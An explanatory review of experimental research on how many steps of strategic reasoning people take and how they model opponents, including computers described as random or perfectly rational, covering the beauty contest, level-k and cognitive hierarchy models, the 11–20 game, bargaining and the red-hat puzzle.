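# How deeply people think a machine reasons: strategic depth against human and computer opponents

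## What is depth of reasoning, and how do games measure it?

Depth of reasoning is the number of steps of "I think that they think" a player carries out before choosing. The term comes from behavioural game theory, the part of economics that compares how people play games with how perfectly rational players would. John Maynard Keynes gave the classic illustration in 1936, likening the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers guess which faces other readers will find the most beautiful. A reader can pick the face she likes, the face she thinks most readers like, or the face she thinks most readers expect most readers to pick. Keynes believed that some people go on to "the fourth, fifth, and higher degrees", and Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, take his wording to mean that he expected few to go past the third. Laboratory experiments since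 the 1990s have largely supported that expectation.

Those experiments set people against people. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) considers games against machines. It is a research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to avoid conflict between advanced AI systems. In a part on systems that keep a human in the loop, where human responses will determine how chances for cooperation or conflict turn out, Clifton noted that people in experimental games tend to model their counterparts as reasoning less deeply than they do themselves. But this may not hold when people face "computers they believe to be highly intelligent". Clifton asked how people model the reasoning of such computers, and what this implies for limiting the damage in dealings between the two.

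Clifton illustrates the claim about human counterparts with one game, the beauty contest, which most of the later work on machines also uses.

### The beauty contest

Players in a group each choose a number from 0 to 100 at the same time. The winner is the player whose number is closest to a fixed fraction, often two thirds, of the group's average, and players who tie split the prize. With a fraction of two thirds, an average of 45 gives a target of 30. In Keynes's newspaper contest the fraction is in effect one, so each further step of reasoning leaves a guess unchanged. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, points out that an experimenter could not then tell one step from the next.

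With two thirds, each step leaves a trace. Suppose a player thinks the others will name numbers at random. Their average will be about 50, so she should name two thirds of that, 33.3. If she thinks the others have all got that far, she should name 22.2. One more step gives 14.8, another 9.9, and after k steps the number is 50 × (2/3)^k. (Her own number also pulls the average down a little, which in a large group she can ignore.)

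The numbers shrink towards 0, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. If somebody names a positive number, the situation is not an equilibrium, because the target lies below the highest number named, and whoever named it could improve her chances by going lower. When everyone names 0, nobody has a reason to change.

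Players can also reach 0 by reasoning down from the top of the scale. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and a player never does better by choosing a number above 66.7 than by choosing 66.7. If everyone sees this, the target can't exceed 44.4, and so on. With whole numbers, reaching 0 takes eleven rounds of elimination, according to Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. A player who reasons all the way to 0 has to make strong assumptions about strangers, namely that they are rational, that they believe the others are rational, and so on.

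Nagel ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people who sat far apart in a classroom. Each group played four rounds. After every round the experimenter wrote all the numbers, the average and the target on the blackboard, and the winner received 20 Deutschmarks, about $13 at the time. Three groups (48 people) played with a fraction of one half, four groups (67 people) with two thirds, and three groups (51 people) with four thirds. The first round matters most for measuring depth because nobody had yet seen how the others behaved.

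When the fraction was two thirds, the average first choice was 36.73. No one in the two-thirds or one-half groups chose 0, and only 6 percent chose a number below 10. People did not choose at random either, since almost half of the choices were near 33.3 or 22.2 (Nagel counted 30 to 37 and 20 to 25 as near) and few were between the two. Only 6 to 10 percent were at the third step or beyond.

Choices changed with the fraction, which is evidence that people were not simply picking numbers they like, such as 33. With one half, the steps fall at 25 and 12.5, and the average choice dropped to 27.05. With four thirds, the steps rise from 50 to 66.7 and 88.9, and the average was 60.12. The data also fit a start from 50 better than a start from 100. Players who worked by elimination from the top would have clustered at 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6 in the two-thirds groups, and Nagel did not find that pattern.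 In the four-thirds groups, every step from 100 stays at 100, so a start from 100 cannot explain the clusters lower down.

Given the numbers that players in the two-thirds groups named, the best first number was about 25. Roughly a quarter of the players named a number close to that, and a player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to them.

The numbers fell over the next three rounds, and in one two-thirds group the average went from 39.7 to 28.6, 20.2 and 16.7. Nagel tested whether people were learning to think further ahead by counting the steps in each round from the previous round's average instead of from 50. The most common depth stayed at two steps throughout. A simpler rule fitted the changes better. Players who had aimed too high, relative to the last average, aimed relatively lower next time, and players who had aimed too low did the opposite. About 73 percent of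 the changes went in the direction this rule predicts. So a group can approach the equilibrium without its members reasoning more deeply.

### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

The steps in the beauty contest are an instance of a general model that economists call level-k, which sorts players by level. A level-0 player doesn't reason strategically and either picks at random or takes whatever option stands out. A level-1 player assumes that all others are at level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player does the same assuming that all others are at level 1, and so on, with a level-k player assuming that all others are at level k−1. To apply the model to a new game, a researcher needs a description of how level-0 players behave and the share of the population at each level.

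Level 0 may exist mainly as an assumption that level-1 players make about their opponents. In 1994, Stahl and Wilson sorted people by their choices in ten matrix games. About half fitted level 2, a quarter fitted level 1 and a quarter played the equilibrium, with almost nobody at level 0. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) review this work and caution that a player's level measures her sophistication or, more precisely, her belief about her opponents' sophistication.

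That belief is rather odd in the level-k model. A level-5 player thinks that everyone else is at level 4, although hardly anyone is, and the further up a player climbs, the worse her picture of the population becomes. Camerer and colleagues repaired this with the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player best-responds to a mixture of all the levels below her own. They assume that the share of the population at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

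f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Here τ (tau) is the average number of steps in the population, and it is the only number a researcher has to estimate. The formula has a simple motivation. The ratio of people at one level to people at the level below is τ/k, which gets smaller as k grows, as one would expect if each further step puts more strain on working memory. A level-k player knows the true proportions of the levels below her and leaves out everyone else, so that her belief about the share at some lower level h is

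g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

Take τ = 1.5. Then about 22 percent of people are at level 0 and 33 percent at level 1. A level-2 player sees only these two kinds, and after rescaling she believes that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. In the beauty contest she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and she names two thirds of that, about 26.7. In the level-k model the same player would have named 22.2. The gap widens further up:

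| Level | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Number under level-k | Number under the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the level-k model, choices approach 0 as players reason through more steps. In the cognitive hierarchy model, they level off at about 22.3, because a very deep reasoner has a nearly correct picture of the population and knows that most people stop early. This makes it hard to infer depth from a choice. A player who names 22 could be a two-step reasoner who thinks everyone else reasons one step, or a very deep reasoner with an accurate view of the other players.

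How large is τ in practice? Camerer and colleagues estimated it for 24 sets of beauty-contest data and got a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The spread between groups is wide:

| Players | Average number named | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|
| Company chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| German students (Nagel's two-thirds groups) | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
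| Newspaper readers who sent in entries | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Higher stakes also seem to increase the estimate of τ. In a version of the game whose equilibrium is 72, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person per round roughly doubled it. The model also generalizes reasonably well to other kinds of games, where half of the 60 estimates of τ fall between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues recommend 1.5 as a working value for a new game, which seems a fair default for students but a poor one for game theorists.

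The cognitive hierarchy bears directly on Clifton's question because every player in it believes that she thinks further than everybody else. Camerer and colleagues assumed this rather than finding it in their data. They reasoned that the brain does not always understand its own limits and that psychologists find people overconfident about their relative skill in many domains. They do offer some indirect support, since a variant in which players recognise that others may be at their own level fitted five sets of data worse. Clifton cites the 2004 paper for the claim that people rate others' depth below their own, but the paper presents a model that assumes this belief and fits well. A low measured depth can also come from a player who could not reason any further.

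### Why the number of players matters

Researchers want to distinguish a player's cognitive bound from her belief about depth. The cognitive bound is the largest number of steps she can reason, whatever she believes about others. Her belief about depth is the number of steps she thinks her counterpart will take. A first-round choice in a large beauty contest reflects both, but in the two-player version the choice no longer depends on that belief.

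If one player names 10 and the other 40, the average is 25 and the target is two thirds of that, 16.7, which is closer to 10. With two players, the lower number always wins because the average is halfway between the two choices and the target is below the average. Zero therefore ties with another zero and beats everything else. This makes it weakly dominant, meaning that no other choice ever does better and every other choice sometimes does worse. A player who sees this needs no view about her opponent and should name 0 whether she faces a genius, a child or a random-number generator.

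The argument fails with three players. Suppose the other two name 20 and 90. If the third player names 0, the average is 36.7 and the target is 24.4, so the player who named 20 wins. If she names 31, the average is 47 and the target is 31.3, so she wins. Her best number depends on what the others choose, so she has to form a belief about what they will do.

Barak and Costa-Gomes turned this difference into a test in an experiment with 72 students on how people play against language models. To count as a strong strategic reasoner, a student had to name 0 in at least one of two two-player contests, find the best answer when shown the opponents' numbers, and make a choice that fit her stated predictions about the other participants. Only 16.7 percent of the students met all three conditions. Six students, or 8.3 percent, named 0 in both contests.

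That is a low rate for a problem that takes one insight, and other evidence also suggests that many players miss it. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts that everyone who takes at least one step will name 0 in the two-player game, which is 78 percent of players at τ = 1.5. Camerer and colleagues report that people name 0 more often with two players than with three, but far less often than the model predicts. When they gave the two-player game to 24 students at Pasadena City College, the average was 54.2, higher than random play would produce. At the California Institute of Technology, the average was 21.7, and 0 was the most common choice. Some of the shallow play in beauty contests must therefore come from people not seeing how the game works, rather than from their beliefs about opponents. It is harder to determine how much of the rest comes from those beliefs, but experimenters have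 found ways to study it.

The comparison also applies to machines. If a person plays the large game differently once she hears that the other players are computers, her cognitive bound has presumably not changed, so the difference most plausibly comes from her beliefs about computers.

### The 11–20 game

The beauty contest has other weaknesses as a measure of reasoning depth. Players can reach a low number by best-responding, by eliminating dominated choices or by recalling the equilibrium from a course, and the number they should name shifts with small changes in belief, as the gap between 22.2 and 26.7 shows. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a game without these problems. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 shekels more.

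The obvious request is 20, the largest sum available and the level 0 choice for a player who prefers not to think about the other player. A level 1 player expects the other to request 20 and so requests 19, giving up one shekel to gain a bonus of 20. Level 2 requests 18, level 3 requests 17, and so on. The bonus isn't taken from the other player, so a player who cares about the other has no reason to forgo it.

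These choices also don't depend on exact beliefs about other players. A level-1 player asks for 19 whether she thinks level-0 players all ask for 20 or pick at random. A level-2 player should ask for 18 as long as she thinks more than 52.5 percent of people will ask for 19.

No pair of definite requests forms a Nash equilibrium here. Undercutting leads down from 20 to 11, and the best answer to 11 is to go back to 20. The equilibrium is a set of probabilities instead, under which each request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average. Arad and Rubinstein compared it with the choices of 108 economics undergraduates in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory:

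| Request | Level | Students | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 5% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 10% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 15% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 20% |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 25% |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 25% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 13% | 0% |

Eighty percent of the students asked for 17 or more, which shows at most three steps of reasoning. Arad and Rubinstein asked the students afterwards, without advance warning, to explain their choices. Nearly all of those who asked for 18 or 19 described the reasoning expected under the model, as did 77 percent of those who asked for 17. Lower requests would imply four or more steps, but many of the students who made them said they had guessed. Only one student described a fourth step, and nobody described a fifth or higher.

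Because this game removes most obstacles to deeper reasoning, the three-step ceiling is stronger evidence of shallow reasoning here than in the beauty contest. Arad and Rubinstein also tested a version that made 20 a more attractive starting point and another that made undercutting cheaper, and report that people reasoned no more deeply in either. Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, found the same shallow reasoning in their own subjects, and it barely changed when people played repeatedly. Time pressure moved choices closer to the equilibrium, but people in a hurry are unlikely to compute probabilities, and Lindner and Sutter allow that the shift may be a coincidence.

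In the 11–20 game, a player earns the bonus only by going exactly one step further than her opponent, so she can miss it by overrating the opponent as well as by underrating them. In a two-player beauty contest, a clever player can name 0 whatever she expects her opponent to do. This difference will matter when the opponent is a machine.

### Does a person have a level?

Georganas and colleagues tested whether depth is a stable trait by having the same people play two families of games, and found some stability in only one. In four "undercutting" games, which share the logic of the 11–20 game, people's levels were moderately stable, and a person who reasoned further than another in one game tended to do so in the next. In six two-person guessing games (relatives of the beauty contest, but without its weakly dominant zero), a person's level in one game did not predict her level in another,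 or even whether she would rank above or below someone else. Short tests of intelligence and strategic ability mostly failed to predict levels in either family.

In one variation, Georganas and colleagues altered the payoffs of a guessing game so that each player had a dominant strategy. Very few players chose it, and overall behaviour hardly changed, which is surprising if people were working out best responses. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning is one of several rules of thumb, and that whether people use it depends on the game and how the instructions are given. An earlier guessing-game experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford found many more people who fitted the model exactly, but its participants had first read longer instructions and passed a test in computing best responses.

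## Do people really believe that others reason less deeply?

If a person's level changes from game to game, her choice in any one game is a poor guide to how deeply she can reason or what she believes about others. A player who names 22 in the beauty contest may be unable to reason further, or she may expect the others to stop at 33. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models can't distinguish these explanations because both assume she believes everyone else reasons less deeply than she does.

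The assumption that others reason less deeply has a practical purpose. To respond best to an opponent who reasons three steps, a player has to follow those three steps and then take a fourth. A player who can take only three steps therefore can't work out how to answer an equally deep opponent, let alone a deeper one. But she can still believe that deeper opponents exist. A chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can still recognize that the grandmaster is the better player.

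Experimenters can separate a player's cognitive bound from her belief about how deeply her opponents reason by changing one while holding the other fixed. They can describe the opponents differently to players of similar ability, or teach a player more about the game without changing her opponents.

### Changing the opponents

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) varied the opponents people faced in the two-thirds beauty contest. They recruited 329 undergraduates at New York University and the University of British Columbia, who played in groups of eight for a prize of $10. In the control treatment, 91 students played against one another. In the graduate treatment, 99 students each faced seven doctoral students in economics who had played among themselves a few days earlier and who, according to the instructions, "have training in these types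 of games". In the computer treatment, 85 students each faced seven computers.

Agranov and colleagues told the students that the computers would pick numbers from 0 to 100 at random, each equally likely. This made the computers level-0 players, so the students didn't have to guess how deeply the computers reasoned. Anyone who can take one step should name 33.3, or 31.8 if they remember that their own number counts towards the average. A deeper thinker should name the same number, because there is nothing further to work out. So the share of students close to 33 shows how many can take at least one step, whatever they believe about other people.

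Only 49 percent named a number from 30 to 37. The rest missed the best answer even though the game didn't involve anyone else's reasoning, so beliefs about how deeply others reason can't explain their mistakes.

| Opponents | Average number | Level 1 (30–37) | Level 2 (20–25) | Level 3 (13–16) | Below 1 | Level 1 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random computers | 34.3 | 49% | – | – | – | 49% |
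| Fellow students | 35.1 | 25% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 51% |
| Graduate students | 28.6 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 10% | 55% |

The share of students at level 1 or above hardly differed between treatments, but how far those students reasoned differed by opponent. Against random computers, they clustered at level 1. Against fellow students, about half of them reached levels 2 and 3, and against graduate students, some chose numbers close to 0. The averages against computers and against fellow students are nearly equal, so they don't show this difference. The difference between the graduate and control treatments is fairly weak across all students (p = 0.078) and clearer among those at level 1 or above (p = 0.032).

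Another treatment provides stronger evidence because the same people faced every kind of opponent. Each of 54 students wrote down eight numbers, one for each mix of random computers and graduate students, from seven computers to seven graduate students. About 43 percent lowered their number as graduate students replaced computers, without ever raising it. This group's average fell from 34.3 against seven computers to 16.2 against seven graduate students. Another 44 percent gave numbers that rose and fell without any pattern and averaged about 45, and most of the rest gave the same number every time.

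For the students who adjusted, 33 was clearly not a limit. They could reason further, and they did so when they had grounds to think that the others would. Naming 16.2 makes sense for someone who expects the graduate students to average about 24, which is close to the two-step number. (Agranov and colleagues also give a lower estimate of this expectation, 14.8.)

This supports part of the claim that people think others reason less deeply than they do, since some of the shallow play against fellow students must have come from a low estimate of their reasoning. But players changed their estimate when they faced different opponents. Georganas and colleagues found something similar when they had people play against the highest and the lowest scorer on a quiz of strategic reasoning. Some players adjusted to the stronger opponent, though neither their own quiz scores nor their levels of reasoning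 predicted which players did.

The graduate treatment also falls outside the standard models, in which no player expects an opponent to reason more deeply than she does. Agranov and colleagues therefore assume that a student takes the graduate students to be exactly one level above her. A level-2 student, who would name 22 against her peers, then expects the graduate students to name about 14 and names a little under 10 herself. She is then playing two levels above her supposed limit, which is awkward if levels measure limits. Agranov and colleagues reply that once she has made the assumption, she needs to work out only one more best response.

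### Depth as a matter of effort

The experiment does not show when a player's own limit, rather than her beliefs about her opponent, determines how deeply she reasons. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) proposes a model in which both matter and depth depends on the game rather than being a fixed trait of the player.

The steps are those of the level-k model, but each one now has a price. The k-th step has a cost, c(k), which reflects her ability, and a value, v(k), which depends only on the payoffs of the game. She keeps going until the next step would cost more than it is worth, so her cognitive bound is the first k for which

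c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k+1) > v(k+1)

Suppose every step is worth 20 to her and the first four steps take 5, 10, 18 and 30 units of effort, measured on the same scale. She takes three steps. If higher stakes make each step worth 40, she takes the fourth as well. Alaoui and Penta claim only that people's thinking changes with the payoffs as if they made this calculation, not that they actually make it.

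A player's cognitive bound is the maximum number of steps she can reason, and her beliefs about her opponent determine how many she takes within that limit. In the 11–20 game, a player who can reason five steps takes three and asks for 17 if she expects her opponent to take two. If she thinks her opponent is more sophisticated than she is, she takes all five and asks for 15. The model therefore allows a player to believe that her opponent reasons more deeply than she does, and it still predicts her choice.

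Alaoui and Penta tested this with a modified 11–20 game in which players who ask for the same number each get 10 extra. The best answer to 11 is then 11 rather than 20, so best responses no longer cycle and a lower request always means a higher level. *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (2017) describes the results and adds new treatments. The main experiment had 120 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. In half of the sessions, the experimenters labelled students by field, as "math and sciences" or "humanities", and in the other half by their score on a test of strategic reasoning, as "high" or "low". Players knew their own label and their opponent's. The analysis combines the maths and science students with the high scorers (here, the high group) and the humanities students with the low scorers (the low group).

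Both groups asked for lower numbers when they played against someone from the high group. Students in the low group evidently thought the high group reasoned more deeply than their own group did. Play also became deeper against every type of opponent when the bonus for undercutting rose from 20 tokens to 80, or from 1 euro to 4.

### Teaching the player

These results don't show whether a student stopped at her own limit or at what she thought was her opponent's limit. To find out, Alaoui and Penta gave 80 of the students a short lesson in game theory, which they call the tutorial method. They went through the chain of best responses and explained that "infinitely sophisticated and rational players" would both ask for 11. The students then played again, against opponents who hadn't been given the lesson.

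A student who asked for 17 before the lesson because she expected her opponent to ask for 18 has no reason to change her request, since her opponent knows no more than before. But if she asked for 17 because she could not reason any further, she may now ask for less.

| Player | Opponent (without the lesson) | Average change in request after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| High group | High group | −0.71 |
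| High group | Low group | No significant change |
| Low group | Low group | −0.85 |
| Low group | High group | −1.92 |
| No label | No label | No significant change |

Students in the low group changed most when they faced the high group, where the model predicts that their own limits would hold them back. Students in the high group changed when they played each other but did not change significantly against the low group. This second result is evidence against the idea that a lesson ending in 11 simply nudges people towards lower numbers, because a general nudge should also have moved the high group when it played the low group.

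The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment with 60 students who had no labels and knew nothing in particular about their opponents. The lesson made little difference to them. Alaoui and Penta conclude that people in this position essentially assume they are more sophisticated than a randomly drawn opponent. This result comes closer than any other in this area to directly supporting Clifton's claim about human counterparts. However, it is inferred from the absence of an effect in a fairly small group, so it is weak evidence on its own.

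Alaoui and Penta's other technique, the replacement method, applies to changes in the stakes. Suppose the experimenter raises Ann's bonus but not Bob's. Ann may think harder, but she may also expect Bob to anticipate this and adjust, so a change in her play would have two possible causes. Alaoui and Penta therefore had Ann play for the high bonus against a number Bob had already chosen when he and his own opponent were both playing for the low one. Bob's situation stayed the same, so any change in Ann's play came from her own thinking.

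Among the 60 students without labels, raising a player's own bonus lowered requests, with borderline significance (p = 0.054). Raising the opponent's bonus as well lowered them by a further 0.55 on average (p = 0.023). So people seem to consider how much incentive the other player has to think. In an earlier version with 40 students and more complicated instructions, raising players' own bonus changed requests by 0.74 on average when members of the high group played each other, but had no clear effect on the low group.

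The effect of a player's own bonus fits poorly with the conclusion that students without labels were holding back. In the model, thinking further changes a player's request only if she had been at her limit, so at least some of these students were probably at theirs. But the bonus result is borderline, the tutorial result is null, and 60 students are too few to show which result is more reliable.

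### Doubting that others are rational

*Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) approached the same problem without lessons or labels. Few people get far along the chain of beliefs about rationality that leads to 0 in the beauty contest. They may be unable to follow longer chains of "I think that you think", which is a common explanation, or they may be able to follow them but doubt that the others are rational.

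To tell these apart, Friedenberg and Kneeland distinguish being rational from being strategic. A rational player chooses the best response to what she believes. A strategic player has some method for playing, which may not be a good one. For example, she might always pick an option that could pay 6 because 6 is her lucky number. A person's rationality bound is the number of steps for which she reasons about rationality ("I am rational, I believe that you are rational", and so on). Her strategic bound is the same count with "strategic" in place of "rational". If her strategic bound is higher, she can evidently follow longer chains of reasoning than her rationality bound suggests.

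Their experiment used ring games, in which each of four players earns a payoff that depends on her own choice and one neighbour's. Player 1 has a dominant option, which is her best choice whatever her neighbour does. Player 2's payoff depends on Player 1's choice, Player 3's on Player 2's, and so on round the ring. Everyone played two versions of the game in all four roles. The versions differed only in how Player 1's options were labelled.

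If Player 2 believes that Player 1 chooses without any method, the relabelling is irrelevant and she should make the same choice in both versions. If she is certain that Player 1 is rational, only one pair of choices is right. If her choices differ between versions but aren't that pair, she probably thinks that Player 1 has some method but isn't sure that it is the rational one.

In one version, Player 2 earns 16 from option b and 14 from option d when Player 1 takes the dominant option. If she is sure that Player 1 will take it, she should choose b. But if she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Player 1 will follow the lucky number instead, option b is worth 13.2 on average and option d 15.2, so she should choose d. By the usual count, she has then failed to take the second step of reasoning about rationality, although she has thought carefully about what Player 1 might do.

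Friedenberg and Kneeland could classify 267 of their 295 students at University College London. Of these, 159 (60 percent) had a strategic bound above their rationality bound. Half of the students had a strategic bound of 4, the highest the game can detect, while 81 percent had a rationality bound of 1 or 2. Doubting others also went with higher expected earnings. Among students with a strategic bound of 4, expected earnings were £14.61 for those with a gap between the two bounds and £13.31 for those without one. At a strategic bound of 3, the figures were £15.44 and £14.06.

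Friedenberg and Kneeland regard 60 percent as a minimum, because they credit each student with the highest rationality bound and the lowest strategic bound that fit her choices. The figure is a minimum only if students changed their choices between versions on purpose. A student who switched by mistake as Player 4 could count as a four-step reasoner. As a check, half of the students played a different pair of games in which Player 1's payoffs changed but the fully rational choices stayed the same. If departures from those choices were only mistakes, they should look alike in both groups. They clearly differed for Player 2 but not significantly for Players 3 and 4, so the evidence is good for short chains of reasoning but weaker for long ones.

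Most of these students do seem to have a modest opinion of other players. The choices of 88 percent fit a model in which a player thinks that the others are either rational or following a rule of thumb, such as going for the largest possible payoff. In this model, players have a belief about how likely others are to be rational, whereas in the level-k model they believe that others stop reasoning one step earlier than they do.

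### An opponent who reasons further than the player can

A player who believes that her opponent reasons more deeply than she can is unable to predict the opponent's choices in the way that the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models require. She can still believe that the opponent is rational, but she doesn't know what a rational opponent will do. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, looked for such players by asking people how much they would value playing each of two games. The table gives the player's payoffs, in Canadian dollars, from one important option in each game.

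| Game | Player's option | Opponent picks A | Opponent picks B | Opponent picks C | Opponent picks D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable game | c | 12 | 8 | 0 | – |
| Open game | a | 0 | 12 | 13 | 11 |

In the predictable game, A is the opponent's dominant option, so anyone who believes the opponent is rational can choose c and count on $12.

The open game has no dominant option, so a player has to reason step by step. If she assigns her opponent any level from 1 upwards, she will expect B or C. Option a then pays $12 or $13, and if she is sure of B, she can switch to another option that pays $14. The open game is therefore worth more than $12 to any player who fits the standard models and believes that her opponent is rational. But a player who can't tell what a rational opponent will do sees all four choices as possible. If she thinks they are equally likely, option a is worth only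 $9 on average, and she would rather play the predictable game.

Halevy and colleagues had 235 students at the University of Toronto choose an option in each game, once against an undergraduate and once against a doctoral student in economics. The students then chose repeatedly between playing each game and receiving a fixed sum, which showed roughly how much they valued each game. To exclude students who weren't thinking strategically, the main analysis covers only the 343 cases in which a student chose c in the predictable game.

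In 55 percent of these cases, the student valued the predictable game at least as highly as the open one, which the standard models rule out. The share was 64 percent when the student valued the predictable game at $12 to $12.25 and so seemed confident that the opponent was rational. Halevy and colleagues used two more games to check whether people just dislike larger games or prefer games with a simple equilibrium. With these controls, the share was between 48 and 54 percent.

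These students may have thought that their opponents could outreason them, but if that were the main explanation, more of them should have preferred the predictable game against a doctoral student than against an undergraduate. Of the 144 students whom Halevy and colleagues could compare across opponents, 40 percent departed from the standard models against both kinds of opponent and 32 percent against neither. Only 12.5 percent departed from them just against doctoral students, slightly fewer than the 16 percent who did so just against undergraduates. Halevy and colleagues claim only that the reasoning falls outside the standard models, which could happen if students believed their opponents reasoned more deeply than they did. Many people may also find any opponent hard to predict, whatever the opponent's training.

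### How far the claim holds

Clifton's claim is most plausible as a description of what strategically minded people assume about a stranger. It fits poorly for players who can't find a best response even to a known rule, because their choices are weak evidence of how deeply they think others reason. The assumption also doesn't seem firmly held, since people readily revise it for an opponent with a degree or a high test score. We would therefore expect people's assumptions to depend heavily on how an opponent is described, including whether it is called a computer.

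## How do people reason against a computer they are told is perfectly rational?

An experimenter can describe a computer opponent far more exactly than a human one, because she knows its program. Agranov and colleagues told students that their computers picked numbers at random, so a student had only one step to work out. Other experimenters have instead told people that the computer is perfectly rational. Someone who accepts this has every reason to think as far ahead as she can, so the point where she stops should be her cognitive bound.

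When a player is told that the computer is perfectly rational, doubts about her opponent's reasoning can't explain shallow play. Generosity is no explanation either, because a computer has no use for money.

Chen, Fong and Lin (2024), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, use this method to measure how many steps of reasoning people can take. A player who can take only two steps can't follow a computer that takes ten, and she might give up and guess, but Chen and colleagues argue that she can still use the steps she has. Suppose two players each try to match half of the other's number, on a scale up to 100. A two-step player sees that a rational computer will never go above 50, so she should never go above 25, even if she can't tell which number the computer will choose. The argument is convincing for simple games like this one, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that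 in a game as complex as Go, people may stop trying against a computer they think they can't beat.

### Bargaining with a computer

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, used computers of this kind to find out why people offer each other so much when they bargain. In their game, which lasts up to three rounds, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player refuses, the sum shrinks and she makes the next proposal. In the version that Camerer and Johnson (1993) describe in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, the sum starts at $5.00, then falls to $2.50 and finally to $1.25.

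A rational player solves this game by backward induction, working from the last round to the first. In the third round, the first player proposes again. The second player gets nothing if she refuses, so she should accept almost any offer, and the first player can count on nearly all of the $1.25. In the second round, she therefore has to offer him $1.25, which leaves $1.25 for her. So the first player can offer her $1.25 at the start and keep $3.75.

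Hardly anyone who plays against another person makes such a low offer. Johnson and colleagues found an average offer of $2.11, not far from an equal split of $2.50. When subjects knew they were playing against computers that would follow the backward-induction solution, the average fell to $1.84. After subjects were also taught backward induction, it fell to $1.22.

People offered other people 86 cents more than the equilibrium. Replacing the people with computers removed 27 cents of this excess, and the instruction removed the rest. Johnson and colleagues argue that fairness can't be the main explanation. If people understood the game and offered more only out of kindness or fear that an offended partner would refuse, they should have offered computers the equilibrium amount, $1.25. They conclude that most of the excess comes from limited computation and some from fairness. The 27 cents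 may also include some doubt about whether a human partner would work through the game, because the switch to computers removed that doubt too.

Records of what subjects looked at also provide good evidence that the untrained subjects were not working out the equilibrium and then choosing to ignore it. A computerised display tracked which sums they viewed, in what order and for how long. To work backwards, a player has to study the last round before she can settle the first. Subjects without instruction did not look at the sums in the right order, or for long enough, to do this.

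Johnson and colleagues also had trained subjects bargain with untrained ones. Offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between $2.11 and the equilibrium of $1.25. Knowing the solution was not enough to bring offers down to the equilibrium when the partner did not know it.

*High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) reports that contestants on the American television show *The Price Is Right* failed to work backwards correctly, based on more than 40 years of data. They were playing for much more than a few dollars, so small stakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation for such failures.

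### The red-hat puzzle

The bargaining game requires backward induction over only three rounds. A logic puzzle about coloured hats, also known as the dirty faces game, lets experimenters vary the number of steps of reasoning while keeping everything else the same.

Four players each wear a red or a white hat and can see every hat except their own. A referee announces that at least one hat is red and asks all of them at once what colour they are wearing. They can answer "red", "white" or "I can't possibly know". Everyone hears the answers, and the referee asks again until all the players have worked out their colour.

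Suppose Ann sees three white hats. The red one must be hers, and she can say so immediately. This takes one step.

If Ann sees one red hat, on Bob, she can't tell her own hat's colour at first. But she can work out that if her hat were white, Bob would see only white hats and answer "red" in the first round. If he answers that he can't know, he must see a red hat, which can only be Ann's. Either way, Ann knows her colour in the second round, after two steps of reasoning.

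Now suppose Ann sees red hats on Bob and Carol. If her own hat is white, Bob and Carol each see just one red hat, so they are in the position Ann was in before. In the first round they will both say they can't tell, and in the second they will both answer "red". If they still can't tell in the second round, Ann's hat must be red, and she can say so in the third. In general, a player who sees m red hats needs m + 1 steps.

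Ann's reasoning works only if the others answer correctly. If Bob says he can't know because he hasn't understood the puzzle, Ann will wrongly conclude that her hat is red. With human partners, a player can therefore fail because she reasons badly, because her partners do, or because she suspects that they do.

In *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, Bayer and Renou (2016) removed this problem by giving each player three computers as partners. They told players in the instructions that the computers "ALWAYS choose the logically CORRECT answer". Of the 249 subjects, mostly students in Adelaide, 129 played a single puzzle, and those who solved it entered a draw for prizes of A$300. The others played a series of 7 or 14 puzzles, starting with a sum of money and losing A$2.50 for each mistake. Each puzzle ended when the player made a mistake or correctly named her colour.

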